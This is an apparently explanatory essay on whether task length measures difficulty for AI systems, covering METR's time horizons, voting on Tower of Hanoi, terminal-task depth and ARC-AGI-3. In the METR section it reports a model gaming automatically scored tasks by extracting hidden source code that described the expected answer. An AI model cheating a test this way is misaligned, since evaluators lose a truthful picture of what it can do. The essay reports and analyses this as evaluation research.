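The company used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length. On single moves it made roughly one mistake in 1,000, and the rate didn't rise noticeably with the number of disks. Unaided, it would have made about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. The software therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each reply is right with probability p, all wrong replies agree with one another, and the required lead is k votes, then:

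chance of choosing the right move = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%.

The formula assumes that the replies err independently, so the researchers also looked for mistakes that copies of the model would share. They discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong. In one discarded reply, the model reasoned as if it could move disk 2 from underneath disk 1. It then found three legal moves where the strategy should have left only one, and wrote "Wait, maybe the stacks are not as we think". Discarding such replies reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

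The run took more than three million calls and finished without a wrong move, though one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Larger reasoning models had similar error rates on single moves, and the researchers estimated that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more. They also calculated that cost rises only slightly faster than the number of moves, as long as each call covers one move. If each call covers many moves, the copies rarely agree on the whole sequence, and the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

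Voting had helped very little when Sinha and colleagues tried it with a Gemma3 model on their addition task. It may have worked better for Cognizant because Cognizant's model wrote out its working before each move and never saw a record of earlier mistakes. The model's steps were already very reliable, so the votes only had to correct rare errors.

The run is strong evidence that length by itself need not stop an AI system, even one built on a weak model. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the run didn't test planning. They note that LLMs most often suggest this same strategy when they aren't given one, so a model might have been able to supply it too.

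In a smaller experiment, Cognizant let the agents divide the work themselves. Some proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated until the parts were simple enough to answer directly. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers tested and about 95% of the six-digit pairs. But schools teach standard ways of splitting up multiplication, so the agents may have been using a familiar plan.

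The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way. River crossing is a small example of why a problem might be hard to divide. Whether a boatload is a good choice depends on crossings several moves later, so a model that handles one move at a time may often choose badly. If most copies make the same bad choice, voting will select it.

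## Human-timed tasks: using hours of work as a measure of difficulty

Researchers can lengthen the Tower of Hanoi by adding disks, but they can't lengthen ordinary work this way. To compare ordinary tasks by length, METR times skilled people doing them and states a model's time horizon in those human hours. METR calls the horizon "a measure of the difficulty of a task", not of the time an AI spends on it. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) likewise describes human completion time as the score for each task's difficulty. Both treat length as difficulty, which is only partly justified.

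### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can score. The collection it introduced in 2026 has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They include looking up a fact online, which takes a person about four minutes, and jobs that take up to 30 hours.

METR then pays professionals in these fields to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt affects the result less than it would in an ordinary average. If three engineers succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the 2 hours 20 minutes an ordinary average would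 give. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times, for example because too few people succeeded, and it uses an expert's estimate instead.

Next, METR runs the model on every task several times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest:

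success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success (its 50% horizon), and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR's 50% and 80% horizons for GPT-5 imply a b of about 0.8. The curve gives GPT-5 a 64% chance on tasks half as long as its 50% horizon and a 36% chance on tasks twice as long. Because the curve uses the logarithm of human time, going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same proportion as going from eight hours to sixteen.

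METR also limits the influence of large families of similar tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR weights each task by one over the square root of the size of its family. Sixteen variants of one task therefore count as much as four unrelated tasks.

An agent usually completes a task that takes people two hours in much less time. METR explains that agents often write code in one attempt, while people build it up by trial and error, and that agents need to look up fewer things. So some of the human hours go into typing, searching and retrying, which may hardly slow a model down.

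### Why hours predict a model's success

When Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, the best models completed almost all tasks that take people less than four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that take people more than about four hours. Using the larger collection and newer models, Nguyen and Fithian also found that human time strongly predicts success across the collection as a whole.

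METR's definition of a task probably contributes to this. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could divide them up. The same applies to searching 10 million words for a few particular facts. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

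This rule is sensible, and it makes METR's hours a closer measure of complexity than a simple count of labour would be. Under it, two of the jobs that Sequoia classed as a century's work, cross-referencing clinical trials and reading support tickets, wouldn't qualify as very long tasks. But the rule also excludes the clearest cases of work that is long and easy, such as addressing a thousand envelopes. METR's results therefore show that hours predict success when a task's length can't come from repetition alone, but not that hours would predict it equally well for jobs in general.

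In a January 2026 METR note on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa mentions another possible bias. Like most benchmark developers, METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two. It would therefore be less likely to include a long task that models already found easy, which could also make the link between length and difficulty look stronger than it is.

### Equal hours, unequal difficulty

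Deborah Raji, who studies the evaluation of AI systems, told MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that a longer task isn't necessarily a harder one. METR's own results support this, since GPT-5 succeeded every time on some tasks near its horizon and failed every time on others of similar length. An employer therefore learns little from GPT-5's two-hour horizon about whether it can do a particular two-hour task.

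METR's calculation also leaves out how many people fail, which is the most direct evidence of difficulty. Suppose ten engineers look for an obscure fault in a program. One finds it in 40 minutes, and nine give up after five hours. The average of the successful times is 40 minutes, the same as for a routine task that all ten finish in 40 minutes. METR might reject that time because so few people succeeded, and use an expert's estimate instead. But an estimate in hours still wouldn't show that nine of the ten engineers failed.

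Kwa defends leaving out failures on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. He writes that METR's measured task lengths would increase if it counted a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. That would keep hard tasks from looking short, but the measure would not distinguish tasks that take everyone a long time from tasks that most people fail.

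Human times also include time spent getting to know the task. METR compares the people it hires to new employees or freelance contractors, who know much less about a project than its regular staff. A regular engineer might need ten minutes for a repair that takes a newcomer two hours, most of it spent finding the right file. Those two hours may greatly overstate the difficulty for a model that can read the whole program in seconds. However, human times don't include a person's years of training, a weakness that METR's measure shares with Ngo's t-AGI scale.

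### A range where longer tasks were barely harder

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data, using a method from the statistics of exams. A question gets a high difficulty score if only the strongest students answer it correctly, and a student who answers such questions gets a high ability score. They estimated both kinds of score for tasks and models from the pattern of successes and failures. In the same calculation, they estimated how difficulty changes with human time, without assuming that every doubling adds the same amount.

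They found that model difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, and rose fairly steadily with task length outside that range. Moving a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. The finding covers only model difficulty, so it doesn't show whether people found the 30-minute tasks harder than the 3-minute ones or just took longer to do them.

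Nguyen and Fithian also tested their curve's predictions by repeatedly fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting the results on the rest. Their curve beat a version of METR's on all 12 measures of accuracy, though the difference was uncertain for most individual models. The largest improvements were for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves.

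The flat range therefore does little to change how we should judge recent models, but a similar one could appear among longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily beyond the current limit of about 30 hours. If tasks between 50 and 500 hours turned out to be about equally hard for models, a small gain in ability could raise a model's horizon tenfold. If difficulty rose steeply over that range, a large gain might barely extend the horizon.

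METR's chart may still be a good record of progress. When Nguyen and Fithian put their ability scores on the same scale as METR's horizons, without converting each score into the matching number of hours, the two sets of figures were almost identical. METR may thus be measuring ability on these tasks quite accurately even where its conversion to hours is misleading. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical problems, is similarly cautious, treating horizons as summaries of success on one benchmark that depend on the choice of tasks and human times.

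### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often rests on a few attempts or an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, which widened the range of plausible values for a model's horizon by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would have a much larger effect, raising or lowering horizons by a factor of 2.3. A model listed at 10 hours could then have a true horizon of about 4 or 23 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

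The doubling time, which is how long the leading horizon takes to double, was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that scales all task times by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. Suppose the leading horizon rises from one hour to four in eight months, which is two doublings. If every task really takes people twice as long as METR estimates, the horizon rose from two hours to eight, which is still two doublings.

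An error that grows with task length wouldn't cancel out. One such error would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, making those tasks look too short. METR would then probably be underestimating the growth in horizons, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether this happened. METR has also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and uses estimates for the rest, a problem that Kwa says his colleague Tom Cunningham raised. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

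The choice of tasks also affects the measured rate of progress. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR used slightly different sets of models in the two calculations, but it thinks the new tasks probably also have a somewhat different distribution of difficulty. Horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. This made the measured growth between them faster, although the models themselves hadn't changed.

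METR's figures for individual models are also imprecise. On the expanded collection, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, but the plausible range ran from under 3 hours to more than 12. Kwa advises against reading much into a 10% or 20% difference between two models. An increase from one hour to a day, however, is far larger than these errors.

### Other kinds of work

A model can have very different horizons for different kinds of work. Kwa reports that when METR applied its method to mathematics, the horizons were fairly similar to those for software. For tasks that involved using a computer by looking at the screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models saw the screen poorly. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. These figures predate Astra, which OpenAI's president presented as a large advance in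 computer use. They still show that an hour of human work isn't a fixed amount of difficulty, because a model that could do hours of programming struggled with a few minutes of work that most adults find easy.

In some collections of tasks, the hours a person needs barely predict whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found a weak link between human time and model success on questions about videos. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found that human time was a poor predictor across a broad range of paid work. Kwa adds an example from SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with known prices. OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with how often a model succeeded, and Kwa didn't know why.

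Training may partly explain such differences. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt a task many times and reward correct results. Kwa points out that this method suits any task a computer can mark automatically, and METR's tasks are of that kind. Models may therefore do better on them than on work of the same length that is harder to mark. A long horizon would then partly reflect how much relevant practice a model has had, which matters a great deal under the definition of AGI based on efficient learning but hardly at all under the economic one.

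METR's tasks are also less messy than most jobs. METR rates them on 16 features that make work messy, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the average score as 3.2. No task scores above 8. Even within this range, METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, it found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it. An agent's code can pass every test and still be too badly organised for a company to use.

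These limits matter because, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains, people who share METR's chart often imply or state that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon means AI can automate all jobs. METR's tasks come from a few fields, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. An eight-hour horizon also corresponds to what a newcomer can do in a day, while an employee who knows the project gets much more done.

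The research group Epoch AI raised a related puzzle in its essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, which is why models that can complete hour-long tasks haven't taken over the many jobs that consist of ten-minute tasks. One reason is reliability. A model with a one-hour horizon and a curve with the same slope as GPT-5's would still fail on about 19% of ten-minute tasks. Kwa notes that some work needs a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, especially when mistakes are costly and hard to spot. Another reason is that short tasks can depend on context. Answering a customer's email may take ten minutes, but only for someone who knows the customer, the product and what the company promised last month.

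Companies' own data show a similar gap. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated with METR's method are 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI found for its internal work.

### Longer horizons and weaker judgment

By May 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the leading models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

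The update also included tasks that depend on judgment and have no answer a program can check. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers didn't consider any of them useful. Yet METR rated the designs from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two verdicts are hard to reconcile unless a design can be acceptable in quality without being one that METR would use. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

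METR (2026) had seen a similar contrast in June. When it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model completed some that no public model METR had tested had completed before. But on a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks.

Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. A programmer can find out within seconds whether code passes a test, but a scientist who chooses a new line of research may not know for years whether it was a good choice. A developer can therefore give a model thousands of attempts at the programming task and hardly any at the research decision. The decision might take an experienced scientist only an afternoon, so the time it takes a person wouldn't explain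 why it is difficult for models. METR's Matt Putz expects trends for this kind of work to remain hard to establish. METR can't easily place such tasks on its curve without a reliable way to mark the answers.

A model may also pass an automatically scored task without doing the work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. The human time for a task measures the work its designers intended, so success through a shortcut is very little evidence of whether the model could have done that work.

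### What an hours figure can tell us about difficulty

A time horizon is useful for comparing models across many similar tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon is very probably better at self-contained software work than one with a one-hour horizon. Because METR has a rule against counting repetition, a long horizon is also good evidence that a model can handle complexity, though not that any of the steps were hard.

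The horizon is much less useful for judging a particular task's difficulty. Suppose two software jobs each take a skilled person 27 hours. One is moving a company's accounts to a new program, which requires hundreds of ordinary decisions that must be consistent with one another. The other is finding a flaw in an encryption method, where the person may spend 26 hours on ideas that fail and one hour on the idea that works. Most competent engineers could finish the accounts job, but very few could find the flaw. Both jobs have the same length on METR's scale, yet a model's success on one wouldn't be good evidence that it could do the other.

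METR could make its results more informative by publishing, next to each human time, the share of qualified people who succeeded. If a model failed mainly on long tasks that nearly everyone completes, that would suggest length is more likely the problem, whereas failures on short tasks that few people complete would suggest difficulty. The shares would be rough with only about four attempts per task, though grouping similar tasks would help. METR would also have to exclude people who failed for irrelevant reasons.

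Researchers could also lengthen a realistic task without changing what each part requires, for example by asking agents to update 5, 50 and 500 connected parts of the same program. Each update would need the same skill, so if success fell, the likely causes would be the number of parts and the links between them. METR's collection has each task at only one length, so Zhao couldn't use it to settle whether failure becomes more likely as a task goes on.

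No particular number of hours marks the arrival of AGI. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite time horizon, because it could do anything people can do, however long it takes. If so, time horizons should eventually grow faster than a steady doubling, but there is little data on how much faster. In the AI Futures timelines model, changing only the assumption about how much faster they grow can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

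Very long horizons are also hard to interpret. Most projects that last for months involve other people, while METR's tasks are self-contained. Kwa asks whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project completely alone, or only with the feedback an employee would get from a manager. METR's tasks can't be used to test this, because none of them include a conversation with a person. An employee who spends three years on a project may find the technical work easy but still struggle to learn what the customer wants.

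## Tests that measure difficulty separately from length

An agent can rename a thousand files by writing one short script, finishing in a single reply. It may have to repair an unfamiliar server step by step, running a command, reading the error message and trying something else, because the second fault appears only after it has fixed the first. Measuring tasks by hours of human work doesn't distinguish these two jobs. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* for terminal tasks, in which an agent types commands and reads the text output.

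### Work and depth

Two quantities from parallel computing, work and depth, can describe a task. Work is the number of operations the task needs when the agent already knows everything about the computer it is using. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read the output of one turn before it can choose the commands for the next. A turn is one reply from the model, which can contain many commands or a whole script.

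To define depth exactly, let a strategy π be a rule for choosing the next commands from everything the agent has read so far. Let e be one of the states the computer could be in, since the instructions leave open details such as software versions and file contents. If n(π, e) is the number of turns that strategy π takes to finish from state e, then:

depth = min over π of (max over e of n(π, e))

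Depth is therefore the fewest turns that are enough whatever state the computer is in. Without the maximum over possible states, a strategy based on a lucky guess about the state could finish in one turn, and every task would look shallow.

Steps can depend on one another without adding depth. An agent can write a script that tries one network port and switches to another if the first is busy. It needs a new turn only when it gets output it couldn't have planned for, such as an unfamiliar error. In the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, each of the million moves depends on the position the earlier moves left, but the task has a depth of one because an agent at a terminal could write a program that prints the whole solution.

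Nobody can check every possible strategy, so Huang and colleagues estimate depth by experiment. They tell the agent that it has at most T turns, advise it to combine commands, and cut it off after turn T. They test two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, with limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns. The estimated depth is the smallest limit at which either model passes. They measure work by counting the lines of code in a reference solution. A loop that renames a thousand files takes only a few lines, so simple repetition adds almost nothing to the count.

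The method fails if models ignore the advice and work through the steps one at a time. To check for this, the team wrote ten-step tasks in which each step needs the previous answer, but a plain file lists all the steps from the start. Both models always finished these within three turns, while an older DeepSeek model never did. When the team encrypted each step with the answer to the one before, so that an agent couldn't read ahead, no model finished within three turns.

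### Long tasks that take three turns

Huang and colleagues sampled 734 tasks from six collections. AI systems generated four of the collections, and people wrote or reviewed the other two. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 401 of the tasks, and the results cover only those.

| Collection | Source of the tasks | Tasks solved | Share passing within three turns | Median depth | Median turns with no limit |
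|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMax | AI | 94 | 100% | 1 | 5 |
| FACET | AI | 53 | 92% | 2 | 7 |
| SETA | AI | 91 | 98% | 1 | 5 |
| RST | AI | 58 | 79% | 2 | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | People | 37 | 89% | 1 | 8 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | People | 68 | 90% | 1 | 9 |

Of the solved AI-generated tasks, 94% passed within three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten passed in a single turn, meaning the agent issued every command before seeing any output. TMax's developers had reported an average of 16.3 turns per task, but most of those turns reflected the model's working habits, such as looking at files it didn't need.

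A shallow task can still be hard. On tasks with a depth of one, the models wrote about twice as much text when they had only one turn as when they had no limit, because they had to reason about what they would otherwise have looked up. A short proof of a hard theorem also has a depth of one, since the agent has nothing new to learn from the computer. Depth measures how much an agent must find out as it goes, which is one part of complexity, but not how much insight the commands require.

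At equal work, deeper tasks still tend to be harder for models, but the tendency is modest. Huang and colleagues had pass rates from other models for the two human-curated collections. They ranked the 105 solved tasks by pass rate, depth and work, removed the part of the first two rankings that work could predict, and correlated what was left. The correlation was −0.31, where −1 would mean that deeper tasks always had lower pass rates and 0 no relationship. Once depth was known, the number of turns a model took without a limit did not help to predict pass rates.

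The team also divided these tasks into four groups by high or low work and high or low depth. Tasks high in both were clearly the hardest. Tasks high in only one were no harder than tasks low in both, so extra commands or extra looking alone seems to cause little trouble. An agent that discovers a surprising setting may recover easily if it only has to change one line, but it has far more to reconsider if the surprise affects two hundred lines of earlier work. However, the groups are small, and most of these tasks are so shallow that "high" depth meant only two turns or more.

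The correlation could also arise because models fail hard tasks more often. A model that often fails a task may fail it even when the turn limit is long enough, which makes the task look deeper than it is. To test this, Huang and colleagues repeated the calculation on tasks that DeepSeek had passed both times it ran them without a limit. The correlation strengthened to −0.43, which makes this explanation unlikely.

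The finding that most tasks are shallow is less secure, because it leaves out 333 tasks that DeepSeek couldn't solve. These made up more than 70% of the sample in FACET and RST, and some may be deep. The estimates also depend on which models are used. When GLM tried tasks from the existing collections below DeepSeek's limit, it passed a quarter of them in fewer turns, so a third model might lower the figures again. Some depth also comes from waiting, because the software returns control to the agent after at most 60 seconds, and a slow installation therefore uses up turns while the agent only waits.

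### Tasks built to be deep

Huang and colleagues then built 105 tasks of their own. An AI agent worked in real software, completing each part of a task before writing the instructions for it, and began the next part from the state the last one had left. Nearly all the tasks have six parts, and every part has at least one step where the usual method goes wrong. One part requires packing an installed network plugin into an archive that works elsewhere. A plain archive unpacks without an error message, but the plugin's files still point to their old location, so the agent being tested has to notice this and correct them.

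DeepSeek solved 54 of these tasks, 44 of which had a depth of 40 or more. Giving the model the work in parts was not the main source of this depth. When the team merged the parts of 25 tasks into a single instruction, in 17 cases the depth stayed the same or the model failed within the original limit, and in most of the other eight the depth fell by only one level.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best of the six models tested, passing 47% of the tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44%. Claude's figure excludes 15 tasks that had no valid result, 12 of them because Anthropic's safety filter refused requests, so the two scores don't cover quite the same tasks. The team didn't test Astra, OpenAI's stronger model. It didn't test people either, so the results only measure how difficult the tasks are for models.

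On the six-part tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed a typical part 88% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six parts, these rates become about 47% and 16%, so a gap of 14 percentage points per part becomes a nearly threefold difference in completed tasks. These figures would match the formula pⁿ whatever had happened, because Huang and colleagues calculated each typical rate as a geometric mean, which gives the overall success rate when raised to the sixth power. Testing the formula would require comparing the parts to see whether the sixth was as likely to fail as the first.

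### Does a bigger task make a better test?

In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) advises against making a test harder by asking for more of the same, such as the text from 100 images instead of ten. Bercovich, who writes and reviews tasks for Terminal-Bench, argues that making a task bigger doesn't make it better, because real difficulty is conceptual. The agent should have to think of an approach and work out what is wrong when it fails. A 30-minute task is a better test if the agent spends the time working on the problem rather than waiting for a program to compile.

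The advice fits the finding that tasks with more work but little depth were no harder for models. It also covers what Bercovich calls clerical difficulty. For example, an agent might reconcile a company's invoices correctly but write "$40" in a field that should contain only the number. The test would record a failure, and a reader of the score may conclude that the agent can't do accounts.

The guideline seems to conflict partly with the deep tasks. Bercovich wants difficulty to come from the problem and not from the environment, while Huang and colleagues deliberately built theirs from the quirks of old software. But Bercovich mainly objects to tricks such as hidden memory limits, and counts debugging as real difficulty. The guideline's ideal task still differs greatly from one with six linked repairs, because it fits in two paragraphs and may have a short solution. Which kind of task is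 better depends on the claim being tested. Dealing with misleading software is a normal part of an engineer's job, so deep tasks are useful evidence under the economic definition of AGI. A short problem with a hidden idea is better evidence of a high level of skill.

Terminal-Bench designers start from what a human expert would find hard, but Bercovich warns that this often misleads them. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, while a person would need days. Yet GPT-5 once got stuck in a simple text editor because it couldn't work out how to use it.

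### One order of difficulty or two

The method from exam statistics that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's data, which estimates ability and difficulty together from a record of successes and failures, is called item response theory. In a common version, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with this probability:

success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

The number *a* determines how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If *a* is 1, someone whose ability is two units above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance, and someone two units below has a 12% chance.

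METR's curve is this formula with d fixed as the logarithm of the time a person needs for the task, so a model's ability is the logarithm of its time horizon.

The formula places every question on a single scale from easy to hard. Someone who will probably answer a hard question correctly should then be at least as likely to answer an easier one correctly, if both questions separate stronger from weaker test-takers equally well. The hard-problem argument for AGI requires this to hold for people and models on the same scale. But fitting the formula to models' answers may produce a quite different order of difficulty than fitting it to people's answers.

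For *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard volunteers will work for money. Each model received the tasks as screenshots and attempted each one 20 times. Every model added three small numbers correctly every time, but on average the models correctly counted the zeros in a table of 150 ones and zeros in only 27.2% of attempts. Counting zeros takes a person some patience and almost no thought, and economists usually consider the addition more demanding.

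Length does not seem to explain this, even though the table has 150 entries to check and the sum has only a few digits. The models averaged 97.6% on finding the one pair of numbers in a grid that adds up to ten, which can require comparing as many as 120 pairs. They averaged only 37% on copying nine symbols from an image, one of the shortest tasks in the set. Belotti and colleagues suggest that models have particular trouble with counting and tend to alter unusual characters and spaces when copying them.

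The averages also combine very different results from individual models. The best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time. The experiment limited each answer to 2,048 tokens, including any reasoning, which may have been too few to go through 150 entries carefully. The models date from early 2026 or before, and the newer ones generally did better. Counting zeros is therefore a poor example of something AI can't do, though it was easier for people than for most models of the time.

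### Games without instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI's staff were similarly puzzled when their model GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly on a set of two-dimensional puzzle games, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The Astra results that the AGI Society listed show the same pattern, with a higher score for research mathematics than for desktop work.

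The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that Brockman cited when OpenAI launched Astra. A player sees a grid of coloured squares, has at most seven controls, and must discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), treats a game that has one rule and only grows in size as a design mistake, which would rule out a Tower of Hanoi with ever more disks. Later levels are supposed to be harder because they combine rules that the player learned earlier.

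The scoring also keeps length from dominating. For each level, the foundation compares the number of actions a model took with a human figure:

level score = (human actions / model actions)²

A model that needs 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Beating the human figure earns a small, capped bonus. The foundation scores each level separately, so a 50-action level doesn't outweigh a five-action level just because it is longer, though later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower a model's score.

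People can learn the ARC-AGI-3 games without training, but many of the public ones are fairly difficult by the success-rate test, although the foundation describes the games as easy for humans. It tested 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they saw, and kept a game if at least two people finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people tried and how many finished each of the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. Overall, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and in 15 of the games fewer than half succeeded. The private games, which the foundation uses for official scores, are harder.

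Models improved at the games very quickly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. In September, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with different software. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026) writes in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer version of the model had reached 100% by December.

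The two Astra scores differ mainly because of memory. With the standard software, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. At the same "high" reasoning effort, Astra scored 54.8% with the standard software and 99.9% with the other. The model was the same, so its ability to work out an unfamiliar rule can't have changed. A large part of its failures with the standard software probably came from losing track of what it had already learned, which is a problem of length. The test therefore measured stamina to some extent, although its designers built it to avoid rewarding stamina.

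The higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all use the same software. Neither setup gives Astra hints about particular games. Such hints can produce high scores that don't carry over to other games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers wrote software with three of the public games in mind and tried it on the rest. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation therefore warns against treating scores from software built for particular games as evidence of progress towards AGI.

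The foundation also doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer it hired for the project, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI." The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that fails to learn simple games as well as people do lacks this ability, but one that succeeds at the 55 private games, most of which take a person a few minutes, has demonstrated only a small sample of human skills. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected Astra to struggle with open-ended real tasks.

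The foundation says it aims each version at whatever gap remains between people and AI. It is already working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports will test whether systems can come up with new ideas. A sceptic could complain that the foundation sets a new target whenever a model reaches the old one. This approach makes the series useful for finding weaknesses, but the newest test will always tend to make models look far from human. Anyone judging how general a model is also has to count the earlier tests it passed.

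Those passes need checking too, because practice on similar puzzles can make a puzzle less novel to a model and may make it much easier. The foundation believes that leading models had trained, by accident or on purpose, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling the first two ARC-AGI tests. When the foundation gave Gemini 3 a puzzle as a grid of numbers, the model's reasoning included the right colour for each number, although it hadn't been told which colours the numbers stood for. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation designed the private games to be unlike the public ones, which makes such preparation harder but doesn't rule it out.

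### What a hard question tests

A pocket calculator can instantly multiply two ten-digit numbers. Hardly anyone can do this mentally, so the task is extremely difficult if difficulty is measured by the success rate of unaided people. Yet nobody concludes that the calculator could plan a holiday or follow a film. The multiplication is hard for people because it overloads their working memory, and the calculator avoids that limit without needing any other ability.

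If a woman did the same multiplication in her head, we would learn more about her. She must have an unusual memory and great concentration, which would probably help her with other work. People who do well on one kind of intellectual test tend to do well on others, so an employer can reasonably take a good mathematics degree as a sign that someone will cope with a new job. The degree exams test only a small part of what the job requires, and the employer relies on this pattern among people to predict the rest.

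Steven Byrnes has warned against applying this inference to LLMs and judging their generality by their success on hard exam questions. An LLM may have practised on far more exam questions than any student could read, so it may score well without the abilities a student would need to earn the same score. LLMs are much broader than calculators, and a model that writes code, translates poetry and explains tax law has shown real breadth. But the evidence for that breadth is the variety of the tasks, and the difficulty of any one of them adds very little.

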